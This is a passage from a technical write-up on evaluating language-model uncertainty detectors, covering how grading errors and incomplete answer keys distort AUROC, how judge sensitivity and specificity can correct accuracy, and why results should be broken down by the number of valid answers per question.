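With bad graders, the worst detector looked better than the best one. Even graders with an F1 between 0.8 and 0.9 sometimes ranked the detectors quite differently.

Grading errors can do a lot of damage even when they are random. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, give a formula for a judge that reverses each grade with probability e:

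measured AUROC = true AUROC × (1 − 2e) + e

With a true AUROC of 0.90 and 5% of grades reversed, the formula gives a measured AUROC of 0.86. But the formula is exact only if right and wrong answers are equally common, and the loss is larger for an accurate model. Suppose a model gives 900 right answers and 100 wrong ones, and the judge marks 45 of the right answers as wrong and 5 of the wrong answers as right. Of the 140 answers marked wrong, 45 are right, and the measured AUROC falls to about 0.77.

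*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends having people grade a sample as well, to estimate the judge's *sensitivity* (the share of right answers it accepts) and *specificity* (the share of wrong answers it rejects). These rates can correct the measured accuracy:

corrected accuracy = (measured accuracy + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 accepts 66% of answers, the corrected accuracy is (0.66 − 0.3)/(0.9 − 0.3), or 60%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction is unstable for weak judges and that using the same rates for different models needs justification. Using the same rates for different question types should need justification too, because an incomplete answer key lowers sensitivity mainly on multi-answer questions. The correction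 also can't fix an AUROC, because it doesn't identify which answers were graded wrongly.

Ielanskyi and colleagues reduce the effect of random judging errors by calculating the AUROC separately with each judge and averaging the results. Using four judges roughly halved the random variation. Averaging won't help if all the judges use the same incomplete answer key. The grading method should also be fixed in advance. When the researchers picked the most favourable grader for each test, a detector based on average token probability ranked in the top three 44% of the time, instead of 13%.

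A judge can agree closely with people even when the answer key is incomplete. In *Why Don't You Know?*, the judge and a human annotator agreed on 99.3% of 150 answers to multi-answer questions. But both followed the same guidelines and graded answers against the listed ones, so both could reject a correct answer missing from the list. The sample also left out the two strongest of the five models, where such gaps seem most likely to matter.

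Ilia and Aziz recommend checking the judge as part of the detector test by calculating each detector's AUROC twice on the same answers, once with human grades and once with automatic grades. In their experiments, 100 answers per model and question set were enough to tell good judges from bad ones. For multi-answer questions, the human graders should also look up any plausible answer that isn't in the key.

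### Reporting results by number of valid answers

Even with perfect grades, an overall result can hide how the detector treats different questions. In this invented example, a detector with one fixed threshold checks 100 answers to single-answer questions and 100 to questions with four valid answers:

| | One valid answer | Four valid answers | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 60 | 80 | 140 |
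| Correct answers flagged | 6 | 40 | 46 |
| False-flag rate | 10% | 50% | 33% |
| Wrong answers | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Wrong answers flagged | 30 | 15 | 45 |
| Share of wrong answers caught | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Share of flags that are right | 83% | 27% | 49% |

The overall false-flag rate of 33% differs from the rate for either group and depends on the mix of questions. If 90% of the correct answers came from single-answer questions, the overall rate would be only 14%, although the detector would still flag half of the correct answers to four-answer questions.

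The detector catches the same share of wrong answers in both groups, but its flags are much less reliable on four-answer questions. A flag is correct five times out of six on a single-answer question, compared with just over one time in four on a four-answer question.

False-flag rates measured on small groups need error margins. With these numbers, the 95% confidence intervals for the two rates are roughly 5% to 20% and 39% to 61%, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. It also helps to report how many different correct answers the model gave, because if it always repeats the same one, the test can't show whether the detector wrongly flags variety among correct answers.

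### What each measure reveals and misses

AUROC measures only ranking, so it can't show how many correct answers a system will flag at a given threshold. A detector can also raise its overall AUROC by recognising the type of question. In the example, the model is wrong more often on single-answer questions. Scoring all of those 1 and all the others 0 would give an overall AUROC of 0.62 (with ties counting as half), but would be no better than guessing within each group.

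PRR measures how much a system gains by withholding uncertain answers, but not which questions go unanswered. If the system in the example withheld every flagged answer, the share of correct answers among those it gave would rise from 70% to 86%. But it would also withhold 55 of the 100 answers to four-answer questions, 40 of them correct.

*Calibration error* measures the gap between confidence and accuracy. Researchers usually group answers with similar confidence, compare each group's average confidence with the share that is correct, and average the gaps. Unlike AUROC and PRR, calibration error reveals when confidence is too low across a whole set of questions. The score must be on a probability scale, so an entropy has to be converted first.

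Calibration errors in opposite directions can cancel out. Suppose a model answers 100 single-answer questions with 40% accuracy and 100 multi-answer questions with 80% accuracy, and a detector gives every answer 60% confidence. Overall accuracy is also 60%, so the overall calibration error is zero, but confidence is 20 points too high on the single-answer questions and 20 points too low on the multi-answer ones. The detector also can't rank the answers, because they all have the same score.

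Agreement with a reference distribution is useful when answer frequencies matter, but it doesn't show whether the answers are true. For requests like "name one desert animal", it is more useful to report how often the detector flags correct answers and what share of wrong answers it catches, with results grouped by how many valid answers each request has.
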